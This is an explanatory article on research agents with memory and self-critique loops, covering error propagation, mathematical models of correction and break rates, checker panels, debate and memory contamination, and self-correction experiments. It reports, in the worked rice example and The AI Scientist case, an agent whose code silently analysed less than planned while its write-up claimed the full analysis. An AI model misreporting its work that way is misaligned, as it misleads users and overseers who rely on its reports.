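# Research agents that remember and check their own work: how errors spread and whether self-critique makes results more reliable

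## How a research agent with memory and self-critique works

A research agent is a software system that searches for information, runs analyses and writes up the findings with little human direction. It is built around one or more large language models, which are programs that produce text in response to text. Each model runs in a loop with tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter, and engineers call a model in such a loop an agent. Some research agents answer questions for users of commercial chatbots, and others produce whole scientific papers. The larger systems divide the work among several agents with different instructions. Many also have long-term memory and a critique loop. Long-term memory is information that an agent stores outside the model and retrieves in later steps, tasks or sessions. In a critique loop, a model criticises a draft and the same or another model revises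 it.

Designers add memory because a model can use only the text in its context window, the stretch of text it processes at one time. When a long run overflows the window, many frameworks drop the oldest text first, and *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) points out that this text may include instructions that still matter. Designers add a critique loop because a model's first draft reads fluently whether or not it is right. Neither part guarantees a true result, because memory can preserve a false statement long after the run that produced it, and a critique loop can fail to catch it.

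### One question through the system

Suppose an agronomist has farm records from five regions and asks a research agent whether warm nights reduce rice yields. The agent in this example passes work from one step to the next much as real systems do.

A planner turns the question into tasks. In the Research feature of the chatbot Claude, the lead agent gives each subagent an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and limits on the task, according to Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025). The subagents don't receive the reasons for dividing the work that way, and may not receive the user's own wording. Early versions passed on too little. After an instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent studied the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. *MarkovSim* (2026), a system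 for computational simulations, deliberately restricts the handoff. Each agent receives only a document in a fixed format, without the previous agent's reasoning messages. The agent that runs the simulation gets the plan but not the problem description behind it. A human engineer approves both documents, which is useful because the executing agent can't check whether the plan answers the right question.

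The searcher reads perhaps a dozen papers on rice and returns a paragraph. The full texts, the searches that found nothing and the passages with contrary evidence stay in the searcher's context window, which no other agent reads. Anthropic compares the loss of information over several such steps to the game of telephone. It recommends that subagents save their output to files and pass the coordinator references to those files.

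Meanwhile the analyst writes code, runs it, reads the error messages and rewrites it. It passes on a number, a plot and a sentence or two, while the code and the failed attempts stay in the log. Information about uncertainty tends to be lost at this step too. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* that the text passed between agents records which option an agent chose but not how close the choice was, so a near-tie and a confident decision can look identical to the next agent. When they included an uncertainty signal with the output, downstream overconfidence fell in every model they tested. Their paper is mainly an argument about interfaces, and its experiments support the diagnosis better than any particular remedy.

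The writer then produces a draft from two summaries. In Anthropic's system, a separate agent goes through the finished report and the collected documents to find where citations belong, so it looks for support for sentences that have already been written. The critic receives the draft, with or without the sources, and returns comments. Unless the system stores that exchange, the released version doesn't show which objections the writer overruled. Finally, the system saves the report to memory, where it may shorten several pages to a line or two.

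### Who criticises, and what the critic can see

In the simplest critique loop, one model drafts an answer, comments on it and revises it using those comments. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) tested this loop for up to four rounds and found that the gains depended heavily on the task. With GPT-4, the preference score for dialogue replies rose from 25.4 to 74.6 per cent, while the solve rate in mathematics rose only from 92.9 to 93.1 per cent. The maths gains were small because the feedback rarely identified errors; ChatGPT responded that everything looked good in 94 per cent of cases. Gains in maths reached five per cent or more when an outside source indicated which answers were wrong.

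Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, connected critique to memory. An actor attempts a task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a third component uses the score and the log to write a lesson. The system keeps the latest lessons, usually one to three, and the actor reads them before trying again. Performance on HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, improved by 20 per cent. However, between attempts the experimenters graded each answer against an answer key, which a working research agent rarely has, and gave the agent the verdict. The result therefore does not demonstrate intrinsic self-correction, in which a model revises its own answer with no new evidence, tool result or outside verdict.

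Newer systems often assign the critique to a different model or to a panel. *Agent Systems for Academic Research Automation* (Beneventano, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) surveys panels that imitate peer review, with separate agents as reviewers, authors and area chairs. Adding critics helps only if they miss different errors. Critics that share a model, training data or a gap in the evidence can all overlook the same error, which is called a correlated miss. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a common case in which the reviewer agent works from the same evidence as the writer, so it confirms that the draft is internally consistent but misses a mistake made earlier in the process.

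What a checker can see limits what it can find, however capable the model. The rice study shows how.

| Material open to the checker | A fault it could find | A fault it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Draft only | The abstract mentions five regions and the results section one | A false statement that the draft repeats consistently |
| Draft and cited sources | A paper cited on rice measured wheat | An analysis that never ran |
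| Draft and logs | The output covers one region | A coding error that leaves no mark in the output |
| Draft, code and data | A rerun gives a different number | Records that were wrong before the study began |

Every row after the first allows a grounded check, which compares a claim with something outside the draft. Beneventano and colleagues argue that critique can point out that a claim looks unsupported, but only checking it against data, code, formal proofs or experiments can establish whether it holds. One system in their survey, data-to-paper, links every number in a manuscript to the line of code that produced it. Outsiders often lack the material for such a check. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 runnable systems and found that 83 per cent released code but only 38 per cent released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce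 a run.

### What the system remembers

The most literal kind of memory is the trajectory record, a stored log of what an agent did and observed on a task, and how the task ended. An agent can use these records to infer a stored rule, which is a lesson, summary or skill that it keeps for reuse. Reflexion's written lessons were an early form. In *AdMem* (2026), a memory system for agents that carry out tasks, the critic writes the entries about how to act, so a mistaken criticism can remain in memory longer than the draft it was about. Records and rules correspond roughly to episodic memory for past events and procedural memory for skills, two categories that *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) traces to cognitive psychology. A reader can check a record against the tool outputs inside it, but the quality of a rule also depends on whether the inference behind it was sound.

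Agents on one project may also share a summary of findings. The best-known design is the "world model" in *Kosmos*, which Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) built for the company Edison Scientific. A scientist supplies a dataset and an objective. In each cycle, Kosmos runs up to ten literature searches and data analyses and adds summaries of the results to the world model. It then queries the world model to propose the next cycle's tasks. A run can last 12 hours and covers on average 1,500 papers and 42,000 lines of code, far more than one context window could hold. At the end, Kosmos writes three or four reports in which each statement cites either a publication or a notebook (a file of code and its output). Independent scientists judged 79.4 per cent of a sample of these statements accurate. Readers can trace each claim to its source, but Kosmos plans from summaries, so a wrong summary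 can misdirect the next cycle before anyone checks the notebook behind it.

A shared archive of papers serves many projects, and the AutoSci system comes close to being one. Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSci*, present it as covering research from reading to rebuttal. The system keeps structured reading notes on each paper in a long-term region and links them to pages on topics, concepts and methods. A separate region holds the current project's ideas, experiments, manuscripts and reviews, and reusable findings move from there into the long-term region. A later project can start from the notes without rereading the paper, which saves work but also passes on any misreading in them.

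Four operations change or use these stores, and the first is writing. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for memory operations, requires each entry to have content, a type and the identity of the agent. The source is optional, and confidence defaults to 1.0, the maximum. An agent that fills in only the required fields therefore stores a tentative finding as a certain one, without its provenance (the record of where a claim or number came from). AutoSci checks entries before they enter its memory. Fixed rules check each entry's format, an independent reviewer agent checks its evidence and its consistency with existing memory, and the system quarantines entries that fail. Qian and colleagues justify these checks on the grounds that errors in memory can spread to future projects.

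Retrieval brings stored text back into a model's context. *MEMOIR* (2026), a method for managing agent memory, ranks entries by a relevance score plus a bonus and updates their importance weights after each answer. Relevance and past use are not evidence that an entry is true, so retrieval can return an old error that closely matches the topic.

Merging replaces similar memory entries with one shorter entry. *From Long Context to Selective Memory* (2026), a survey, warns that merging can lose details, the order of events or the conditions under which a finding held. For example, a summariser may drop the condition "in one region". *MEMOIR* accepts a merged entry only when its text meets two score thresholds and a length limit. The merged entry gets the highest importance weight among the originals, so a doubtful entry can gain weight when it is merged with a well-used one.

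Deleting an entry can mean anything from ranking it lower to erasing it. By default, *memorywire* hides deleted entries and keeps them for audit, but it can also erase them permanently. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, many systems let entries fade without recording who authorised the removal or how to undo it.

### What counts as factually reliable

A claim in a research agent's report is factually reliable when it is true, the cited evidence supports it, and it accurately reflects what the agent did. A claim can meet some of these conditions but not others. For example, the claim that warm nights reduce rice yields may be true, but it is unsupported if the cited paper measured wheat. A claim can also match its source and be false because the source is wrong. Similarly, a report can accurately describe the agent's analysis but give a false result because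 someone mislabelled the farm records.

Measurements of research agents often capture only part of how reliable their results are. One rubric that Anthropic used defined factual accuracy as whether claims match their sources, but a claim can match its source and still be false. Task success doesn't establish accuracy either. Wang and colleagues note that an agent can finish building software that still contains bugs. Similarly, a research agent can deliver a complete paper whose central claim is false. A reviewer's score mixes factual matters with clarity, novelty and scope. Two papers by AutoSci received 6.3 and 5.8 out of 10 from an automated reviewing service. Qian and colleagues use those scores as a proxy for paper-level assessment, but the scores don't measure what share of the papers' sentences are true.

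### How one false claim gets through and comes back

In the rice study, the plan calls for an analysis of all five regions. The script crashes on a missing column, and the analyst agent edits it until it runs, but the edited script analyzes only one region. The summary keeps the plan's wording and reports that warm nights reduced yields in all five regions. Rasheed and colleagues recount a very similar real case from The AI Scientist, an automated research system by the company Sakana AI. Its plan specified a test at several settings, later versions of the code effectively ran only one, and the write-up still described them all.

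A check can catch the claim at three points. The first is the handoff from analyst to writer, where comparing the summary with the log would reveal four missing regions. The second is the critique of the draft. A critic that sees only the draft will probably pass the sentence, because nothing else in the draft contradicts it, and may ask the writer to make such a strong result more prominent. A critic that can see the code could find the error. The third is when the agent saves the claim to memory, but a check that compares the claim only with the released report will miss the error because the two agree.

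Once the claim is in memory, it can resurface in two ways. One is error propagation, in which an existing error affects later work that relies on it. For example, a year later the agronomist asks which regions need heat-tolerant rice, the planner retrieves the entry, and the new report recommends the variety for all five.

Error reproduction takes longer and is harder to undo. The error shapes new records, and the agent infers the same error again from them. Because the stored claim covers every region, the planner for a follow-up study saves time by sampling the one region that already has clean data. The effect appears there again, and the agent logs the run as a confirmation. From this new record it infers a stored rule that warm nights reduce rice yields in every region. If the agronomist later discovers the fault in the first study and deletes its entry, the rule stays in place because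 its recorded source is the second study.

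## What simple mathematics says about checking and remembering

The false claim about rice passed a critic and was then stored in memory. How often that happens depends on how often a critic repairs an error, how often it damages correct work, how often several critics miss the same error, and how often an agent copies a mistake from its own records. Three simple mathematical models show how these rates combine. The numbers in them are illustrative, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, and are not measurements of any system.

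### Repeated critique

Suppose a draft makes 100 claims and 80 of them are true, so its accuracy a is 0.80. The correction rate r is the share of wrong claims that a round of critique turns into right ones. The break rate b is the share of right claims that the round makes wrong or removes. After one round, accuracy is

a(1 − b) + (1 − a)r

The first term is the true claims that survive the critique, and the second is the false claims that it repairs. With r = 0.30, the critique repairs 6 of the 20 false claims. If b = 0.05, it breaks 4 of the 80 true ones and accuracy rises to 0.82. If b = 0.10, it breaks 8 and accuracy falls to 0.78, although it still repairs 6 false claims.

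The round breaks even when b = r(1 − a)/a, which is 7.5 per cent here. For a draft that starts at 95 per cent, the break-even point is only 1.6 per cent, because there are more true claims to damage and fewer false ones to fix. The critic that raised the first draft from 80 to 82 per cent would lower this one to just under 92 per cent. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, expresses the condition as a ratio. The correction rate must be more than 3 times the break rate at 75 per cent accuracy, and more than 19 times at 95 per cent. At 95 per cent, even a critic that repaired every error would lower accuracy if it broke more than one right answer in 19. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) notes that this matters most for reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly.

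The formula keeps all 100 claims in the count, which suits exam questions better than reports, where a critic can delete claims. If the critic deletes 6 false claims and 4 true ones, 76 of the remaining 90 are true. Accuracy rises from 80 to 84 per cent, although the critic has corrected nothing and the report contains fewer true claims.

Over many rounds, accuracy approaches r/(r + b), the level at which repairs and breaks balance. In the example, this limit is about 86 per cent when b = 0.05 and 75 per cent when b = 0.10. The distance to the limit is multiplied by 1 − r − b each round, so most of the change comes early. The limit doesn't depend on the starting accuracy, so a draft that starts at 95 per cent would fall towards 86 per cent when b = 0.05.

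Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this result for intrinsic self-correction in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, using two rates from the earlier paper *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024). They estimated the rates from a single round and used them to predict an accuracy curve, which closely matched the results of five actual rounds. They tested eight older models, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Llama3-8B, on eight datasets, though not in every combination. When they set Llama3-8B's starting accuracy to values between 0 and 100 per cent, its accuracy moved towards the same final level each time. On school mathematics, the prompt "Are you sure?" pushed that level below the starting accuracy, so repeated checking made the answers worse.

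If an outside verdict prevents every right answer from being changed to a wrong one, b is zero and the limit is 100 per cent. This helps explain the gains in the Reflexion experiments, which supplied such verdicts.

Yang and colleagues assume that the model is given only its latest answer and that both rates stay constant. But research agents often keep earlier drafts and comments in their context, and the correction rate may fall from round to round because the errors that remain tend to be harder to fix. Suppose 10 of the 20 false claims each have a 60 per cent chance of being repaired in each round and the other 10 cannot be repaired. On average, the first round repairs 6 of the 20, or 30 per cent. Only 4 of the remaining 14 are repairable, so the second round repairs about 17 per cent of them on average.

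*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found a difference of this kind between older models. DeepSeek's correction rate levelled off at 20 per cent after one round, while GPT-3.5's reached 68 per cent by the third. The paper hypothesises that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, in the set-up or the logic rather than the arithmetic. If that holds for current models, a better model has a lower correction rate as well as a stricter limit on breakage. However, a comparison of a few old models is weak evidence for the hypothesis.

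Each rate is the product of two probabilities. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) splits correction into the chance of detecting an error and the chance of repairing it once detected. Breakage is the chance of a false alarm times the chance that the resulting revision introduces an error. A critic that detects half the errors and repairs 60 per cent of those has r = 0.30. If the model never learned an obscure fact, however, it has almost no chance of repairing an error about that fact unaided. Better detection then barely improves accuracy unless the check also supplies the correct value.

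### Panels of checkers

Adding checkers should raise the chance of detecting an error, but by less if they tend to miss the same errors. If three checkers each miss 20 per cent of errors, and their misses are independent, all three miss 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent. If 10 per cent of errors are invisible to all three, perhaps because the necessary log is missing, together they miss at least 10 per cent, even though each checker still misses 20 per cent overall.

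| Checkers | Errors all of them miss, if misses are independent | Errors all of them miss, if 10% are invisible to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 9 | under 0.0001% | 10.0% |

When checkers share blind spots, the second checker adds most of the benefit and the ninth adds almost none. Extra checkers also put true claims at risk, which the table does not show. If each checker wrongly objects to 5 per cent of true claims, independently of the others, and any objection triggers a revision, three checkers will cause 14 per cent of true claims to be revised, which could damage them.

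Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, use this reasoning to argue for diverse reviewers. They ran groups of coding agents on open-ended research, and a fresh agent with no memory of the work reviewed every result. They acknowledge that reviewers may miss the same errors, and cite a panel of nine model judges that was equivalent to about two independent votes. They advise adding reviewers only to the extent that they differ, and suggest models from other developers, formal proof checkers, reruns of the computation, and people.

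A reviewer with different blind spots can be useful even if it catches few errors. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that human peer reviewers in controlled trials found only a quarter to a third of planted errors. Suppose a person catches 30 per cent of errors, including 30 per cent of those the models can't detect. Adding that person to the panel of three models cuts the joint miss rate from about 10 per cent to 7. A fourth model with the same blind spot would barely reduce it. This assumes that the person's misses are unrelated to the models', which might not be true if everyone reads the same misleading summary.

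*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) models the same division, between errors a verifier can detect and blind errors, which it can't. Repeated correction removes the detectable errors, but the blind ones set a floor. Editing a draft doesn't lower that floor unless the model also learns from its corrections in a way that reduces blind errors. In the paper's synthetic study, such learning lowered the floor from 33 to 25 per cent.

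### Debate between agents

In a multi-agent debate, the agents on a panel answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again. The system then usually takes a majority vote. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, proved that under certain assumptions, exchanging answers doesn't by itself raise expected correctness.

In their model, each agent keeps a tally for every possible answer and chooses an answer with a probability proportional to its tally. After each round it adds one point for every answer it has read, including its own. If five identical agents each start with 6 of their 10 points on the right answer, three of them answer correctly on average, so each agent's expected tally for that answer becomes 9 points out of 15, which is still 60 per cent. In a particular debate the share may rise to 67 per cent because four agents happen to be right, or fall to 53 per cent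 because only two are. The expected share stays the same from round to round, which makes the sequence a martingale and means that, in terms of the critique model, repairs and breaks cancel on average.

With voting, by contrast, if five independent agents are each right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of them is right 68 per cent of the time, and larger groups do better still. This requires the agents to be independent, as in the panel calculation, and the right answer to be the most likely one. If a wrong answer is the most likely, adding votes makes it more likely to win.

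Choi and colleagues' experiments agreed with the theory. With the small model Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1 per cent over seven benchmarks. The best form of debate among five agents reached 73.8, and a majority vote without debate reached 76.9. With a 32-billion-parameter model, tested on two of the benchmarks, voting again matched or slightly beat debate. These models are much less capable than current ones.

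The theorem assumes that agents count answers without judging the reasons behind them. It also requires each agent's belief to match the average belief of the agents it reads. Identical agents that all read one another meet this condition, as does a single agent that rereads its own answers. Choi and colleagues compare the single-agent case to self-refinement. Agents arranged in a line or ring can violate the condition, although the ring debates in the experiments stayed close to the theorem's prediction.

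Later papers get a different result by changing what the agents take from the exchange. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), agents weight answers by stated confidence. If confidence correlates with correctness, belief in the right answer rises on average. Diverse initial answers also help, but by improving the starting point. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trains each agent to form a private critique of the discussion, and derives the same average rise when that critique tends to favour the truth. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) sets Choi and colleagues' theorem beside an apparently opposing one by Hu and colleagues (2025). In Hu and colleagues' model, agents infer a hidden concept behind the question, and an answer that strongly fits the true concept can improve the next round.

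These results are compatible with the martingale theorem, since each involves an added signal that correlates with the truth. Choi and colleagues added such a signal in an artificial test that froze any right answer as soon as an agent gave it. After five rounds, accuracy on formal logic was 68 per cent instead of 50. A research agent can't be sure which answers are right, but it can open a cited source or rerun a script, and the theorem gives a reason to do this before adding another round of discussion.

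### A memory that grows from its own records

Let e be the share of wrong records in an agent's long-term memory. Suppose each new record is wrong with probability 0.10 + 0.5e. The 0.10 stands for fresh mistakes and the 0.5e for mistakes inherited from stored records. When the memory is clean, 10 per cent of new records are wrong, so e rises. When e is 0.40, only 30 per cent of new records are wrong, so e falls. It settles where the two shares are equal:

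e = 0.10 + 0.5e, so e = 0.10/(1 − 0.5) = 0.20

Reliance on memory has doubled the agent's own error rate. At that point half of the new errors are fresh and half are inherited.

With a filter that admits half of the wrong records and 95 per cent of the right ones, e settles at a lower level, about 0.08. This assumes that the filter catches inherited errors as easily as fresh ones, which is optimistic if it checks new records against the memory they came from. If it halves the fresh errors but admits inherited ones at the same 95 per cent rate as right records, e settles at about 0.12. *MemDoctor* (2026), which planted errors in the memory of agents that handle text and images, supports the more pessimistic assumption. When every record gives the same wrong value and no stored image contradicts it, every check against memory passes. Without outside feedback, the model found nothing wrong in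 two thirds of the planted distortions.

*The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (Franchini, 2025) gives the general form of this model. In an urn model, balls of two colours accumulate, and the current mix affects the colour of the next ball. Franchini's formulas give the same 0.20 and 0.08, as well as the speed of recovery. A memory whose new records are wrong with probability 0.02 + 0.9e settles at 0.20, like the memory above, but recovers more slowly. If both start at 0.60 and grow tenfold, the memory above falls to about 0.33 and this one only to 0.52. An agent that rarely makes fresh mistakes but relies heavily on its records can therefore have a contaminated memory for a very long time.

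Errors carry over still more strongly in a chain where each step relies wholly on the one before. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) analyses this case. Without checks, any constant rate of fresh failure eventually corrupts the whole chain. With a 5 per cent failure rate and checks that catch half of the corrupted inputs, the corrupted share settles at about 9.5 per cent. *Darwinian Memory* (2026) instead models a store that deletes entries that prove faulty when reused. The store's long-run purity depends on the balance between bad entries arriving and leaving. Requiring several failures before deletion protects good entries from a single false alarm.

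Real agents may not follow the linear rule, which has only one resting point. Imagine a memory with right and wrong answers to one question. The agent draws three records at random, then writes down the majority's answer nine times in ten and the opposite answer otherwise. Such a memory has two stable levels, about 15 and 85 per cent wrong, and a few early records can determine which one it reaches. The average across many such memories could be 50 per cent wrong, even though none of them would settle near that level. Franchini works through the same mathematics for customers who copy earlier buyers.

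Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, found this kind of split in language models that answered from a store and wrote their answers back. The agents copied a falsehood more readily when they retrieved more false records. In runs that began with 90 per cent false records, most stores ended up either largely clean or almost entirely false. Only 3.6 per cent of 220 runs finished in between, compared with about 21 per cent if the results had been evenly spread. A filter that admitted records if they agreed with the store made things worse, because it favoured the false majority. These stores never deleted anything, and the agents retrieved records at random. Ranking records by similarity instead changed the share of runs in which false records took over by 50 percentage points, so the exact figures shouldn't carry over to a working research agent.

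### What has to be measured

These models can't show whether critique or memory helps a particular system until someone measures that system's rates. For critique, a researcher needs to record which answers changed, because accuracy before and after is not enough to work out the rates. Reitich cites an early result in which GPT-4's score fell from 191 to 183 out of 200 after it reviewed its own answers. It may have corrected none of its 9 errors and made 8 right answers wrong, or corrected all 9 and made 17 right answers wrong, so its correction rate could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent.

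The rates also depend on the procedure and the tasks, so a designer can't look them up by model. Reitich gave the model Llama 3.2 worked solutions by another model, Mistral, to 500 arithmetic problems. Llama repaired 32 wrong answers and broke 114 right ones, and accuracy fell from 84 to 67 per cent. With the roles reversed, Mistral repaired 263 and broke 10, and accuracy rose from 35 to 85 per cent. Even within one procedure, average rates can mislead if the mix of problems changes. Rates pooled over all difficulty levels predicted accuracy to within 1 percentage point on average when the mix stayed the same. When Reitich reweighted the test towards a single level, the average error grew to 7 points, and using separate rates for each level cut it to about 4.

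The miss rates of individual checkers aren't enough to work out how often a whole panel will miss the same error. If three checkers each miss 20 per cent of errors, all three could miss the same error anywhere from 0 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on how much their misses overlap. Researchers can measure the overlap by planting known errors. For real output, Gusev and Bernal Neira propose that experts check a random sample of the claims agents have accepted, publish the error rate and repeat the audit whenever the models change.

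Testing how memory affects errors requires an experiment that varies the share of wrong records while keeping the tasks fixed, because counting the errors in the store can't separate mistakes the agent inherited from new ones. The experiment also needs to log which records the agent retrieves. As Franchini points out, the share of wrong records doesn't determine the accuracy of the answers, since one false record that the agent consults on every task can do more damage than a hundred it never retrieves.

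## Experiments in which a model rechecks its own answer without new evidence

To measure the correction and break rates of intrinsic self-correction, researchers have a model answer a question, criticise its answer, and then answer again with the criticism in view. Some experiments merge the last two steps into one prompt. The researchers then grade both answers against an answer key and sort the questions into four groups: right both times, wrong both times, wrong then right, and right then wrong. The wrong-then-right group gives the correction rate, and the right-then-wrong group gives the break rate.

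### Gains that depend on the answer key

Some early experiments also used the answer key to stop the loop as soon as the answer was right. The model then cannot change a right answer to a wrong one, and it gets extra attempts only at questions it has missed. Even guessing looks like self-correction under this rule. A program that picks at random among five options is right 20 per cent of the time on its first pick. If it is told when it is wrong and picks again from the remaining options, it finds the right answer by its third pick 60 per cent of the time.

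In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested self-correction with and without an answer key. GPT-3.5's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 75.9 to 84.3 per cent when the key was used to stop revision once the answer was correct. When the model decided for itself whether to change its answer, the score fell to 74.7 after two rounds. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, the same model's score rose from 75.8 to 89.7 with the key and fell to 41.8 without it. GPT-4's mathematics score also fell without the key, from 95.5 to 89.0. The researchers tried three wordings of the feedback request with two other models, and none improved the results.

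Huang and colleagues also traced one apparent gain from self-correction to a poor first prompt. In an exercise from the Self-Refine experiments, a model had to write text that used 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt didn't clearly require all of them, but in the feedback step the model had to identify any that were missing. When Huang and colleagues moved the requirement into the first prompt, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8 per cent of the concepts at the first attempt, and self-correction lowered that to 75.1 per cent. These experiments used models from 2023, and newer ones sometimes improve their own answers.

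### Where a second look helps

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models on puzzles, exam questions and word games. The models' average score rose on every benchmark after revision. The largest gains came on Boolean satisfiability, where the model must set each variable in a formula to true or false so that every clause holds. Finding such a setting is hard, but checking one only requires going through the clauses, which the revision prompt told the model to do. Mistral Large's score on this task rose from 35 to 65 per cent.

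The table gives results for two of the models, with correction and break rates calculated from the published transition counts. BIG-Bench Extra Hard is a collection of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam is a set of expert-level academic questions. "Gemini Pro" refers to Gemini 2.5 Pro on that exam and to a preview of Gemini 3 Pro elsewhere.

| Task | Model | Accuracy before and after | Correction rate | Break rate |
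|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% → 94% | 74% | 0% |
| Satisfiability | Gemini Pro | 97% → 100% | 100% | 0% |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard, short answer | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29% → 32% | 14% | 24% |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard, short answer | Gemini Pro | 81% → 82% | 9% | under 1% |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard, multiple choice | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35% → 35% | 20% | 38% |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard, multiple choice | Gemini Pro | 84% → 85% | 25% | 3% |
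| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11% → 14% | 12% | 77% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice | Gemini Pro | 34% → 35% | 16% | 27% |

The small net gain on the exam came from many changes in both directions. Claude Haiku 4.5 first answered 22 of 200 questions correctly. It then changed 17 of those to wrong answers and corrected 22 others, so it finished with 27 right answers, only five of which had been right the first time. At such low accuracy, many of the right answers were probably lucky guesses, and guessing again produced a different set of them.

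To find out which tasks benefit from rechecking, Stav and colleagues had two language models score each BIG-Bench task on how much reasoning it needs and how easily someone could check an answer without outside information. Average gains correlated with both scores (0.54 for reasoning and 0.65 for ease of checking). Accuracy rose by 16 percentage points on logic-grid puzzles and by 13 on puzzles about who is lying. It fell by 2.5 points on questions about sport, 3.4 on detecting sarcasm and 4.3 on recommending films. Revision also lowered performance in the word game Codenames, where Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in 99 per cent of turns and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

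Some of the BIG-Bench gains may come from extra room to reason, because the first prompt asked for a short answer or a single letter, whereas the revision prompt invited the model to think step by step. Huang and colleagues found the same fault in Self-Refine. On Humanity's Last Exam, both prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, and only two of the five models improved by a statistically significant amount. The satisfiability result is more convincing because the gains are large and the prompt asked for analysis from the start.

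The study also didn't test whether the model would improve more by using the same computing time to answer several times and take a majority vote. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) argues that sampling more attempts leaves faulty intermediate steps in place, so its method has the model repair each attempt before the vote.

### Better answers or more readable ones

In these experiments, a program usually grades each response by searching it for the final answer. If the response breaks off early or uses the wrong format, the program finds no answer and marks the question wrong. A second response that gives the same answer in a form the program can read then counts as a correction.

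In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) separated real changes of answer from cases where the scoring program could not read an answer. Qwen3.5-9B appeared to gain 14.5 points on MMLU, a set of exam questions, but less than one point came from questions where the program could read the answers from both before and after revision. In another test, they took unreadable mathematics answers from the 4-billion-parameter version and had the model continue its text from the words "Therefore, my final answer is". This recovered the right answer in 63.5 per cent of cases, compared with 19.2 per cent for two full rounds of revision.

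A response that becomes readable might also contain a new answer. To isolate the effect of formatting, Chen and colleagues kept the model's reasoning fixed and forced it to end with an answer in the required format. On the affected tasks, this removed a median of 71 per cent of the difference between the apparent gain and the gain on readable answers, so formatting explains most of that difference but perhaps not all.

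The same pattern appeared in two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Apparent gains ranged from 8 to 27.5 points, but none of the net gain came from questions where both answers were readable. Between 22 and 49 per cent of the first answers were unreadable, and the remaining questions may have been easier than average, which would leave fewer errors to correct.

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they respond, often recheck themselves without being asked. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined the reflections that come after such a model's first candidate answer. Usually, less than 2 per cent of them turned a wrong answer into a right one. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), the checks that DeepSeek-R1 ran after answering fixed only five failed answers, all by correcting the format. Asking a model to check its work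 probably won't add much if it has already done so, which fits the small gains for Gemini Pro.

### Which revisions to accept

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* compares policies for choosing between a model's first answer and its revision. It tests 29 open models on three datasets: grade-school math problems (GSM8K), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), and questions about whether a causal claim follows from stated correlations (Corr2Cause). Accepting every revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

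The wording of the request affected how much accuracy fell. In a comparison on BoolQ, 11 models received five versions of the revision prompt, ranging from strongly encouraging them to keep their first answer to strongly encouraging them to change it. Average accuracy fell with all five. It fell least with a neutral request to double-check, while pressing the models to switch made more right answers wrong than wrong answers right.

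The study also tested a gate, a small classifier that decides from the first answer whether to request a revision. It uses features such as the answer's format and the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, and it is trained on questions with known answers. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, the first answers were 80.8 per cent accurate and the revisions 72.3 per cent, while using the gate gave 86.0 per cent. On Corr2Cause, revision raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy from 56.1 to 83.7 per cent, but with the gate, accuracy stayed at 56.1. The surviving records don't establish that the gates were trained and tested on separate questions, so the reported gains may be overstated.

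The largest gain on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B's rise from 17.4 to 43.0 per cent with revision, needs the same caution. In *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026), the same model scored 86.2 per cent on the same 1,319 questions at its first attempt. The first prompt or its settings must have lowered the model's initial score, and revision recovered only part of the loss. Devstral 2's fall on BoolQ, from 91.4 to 30.5 per cent, is equally suspicious. Random guessing would score about 50 per cent on yes-or-no questions, so unreadable answers are a likely cause of a score this low.

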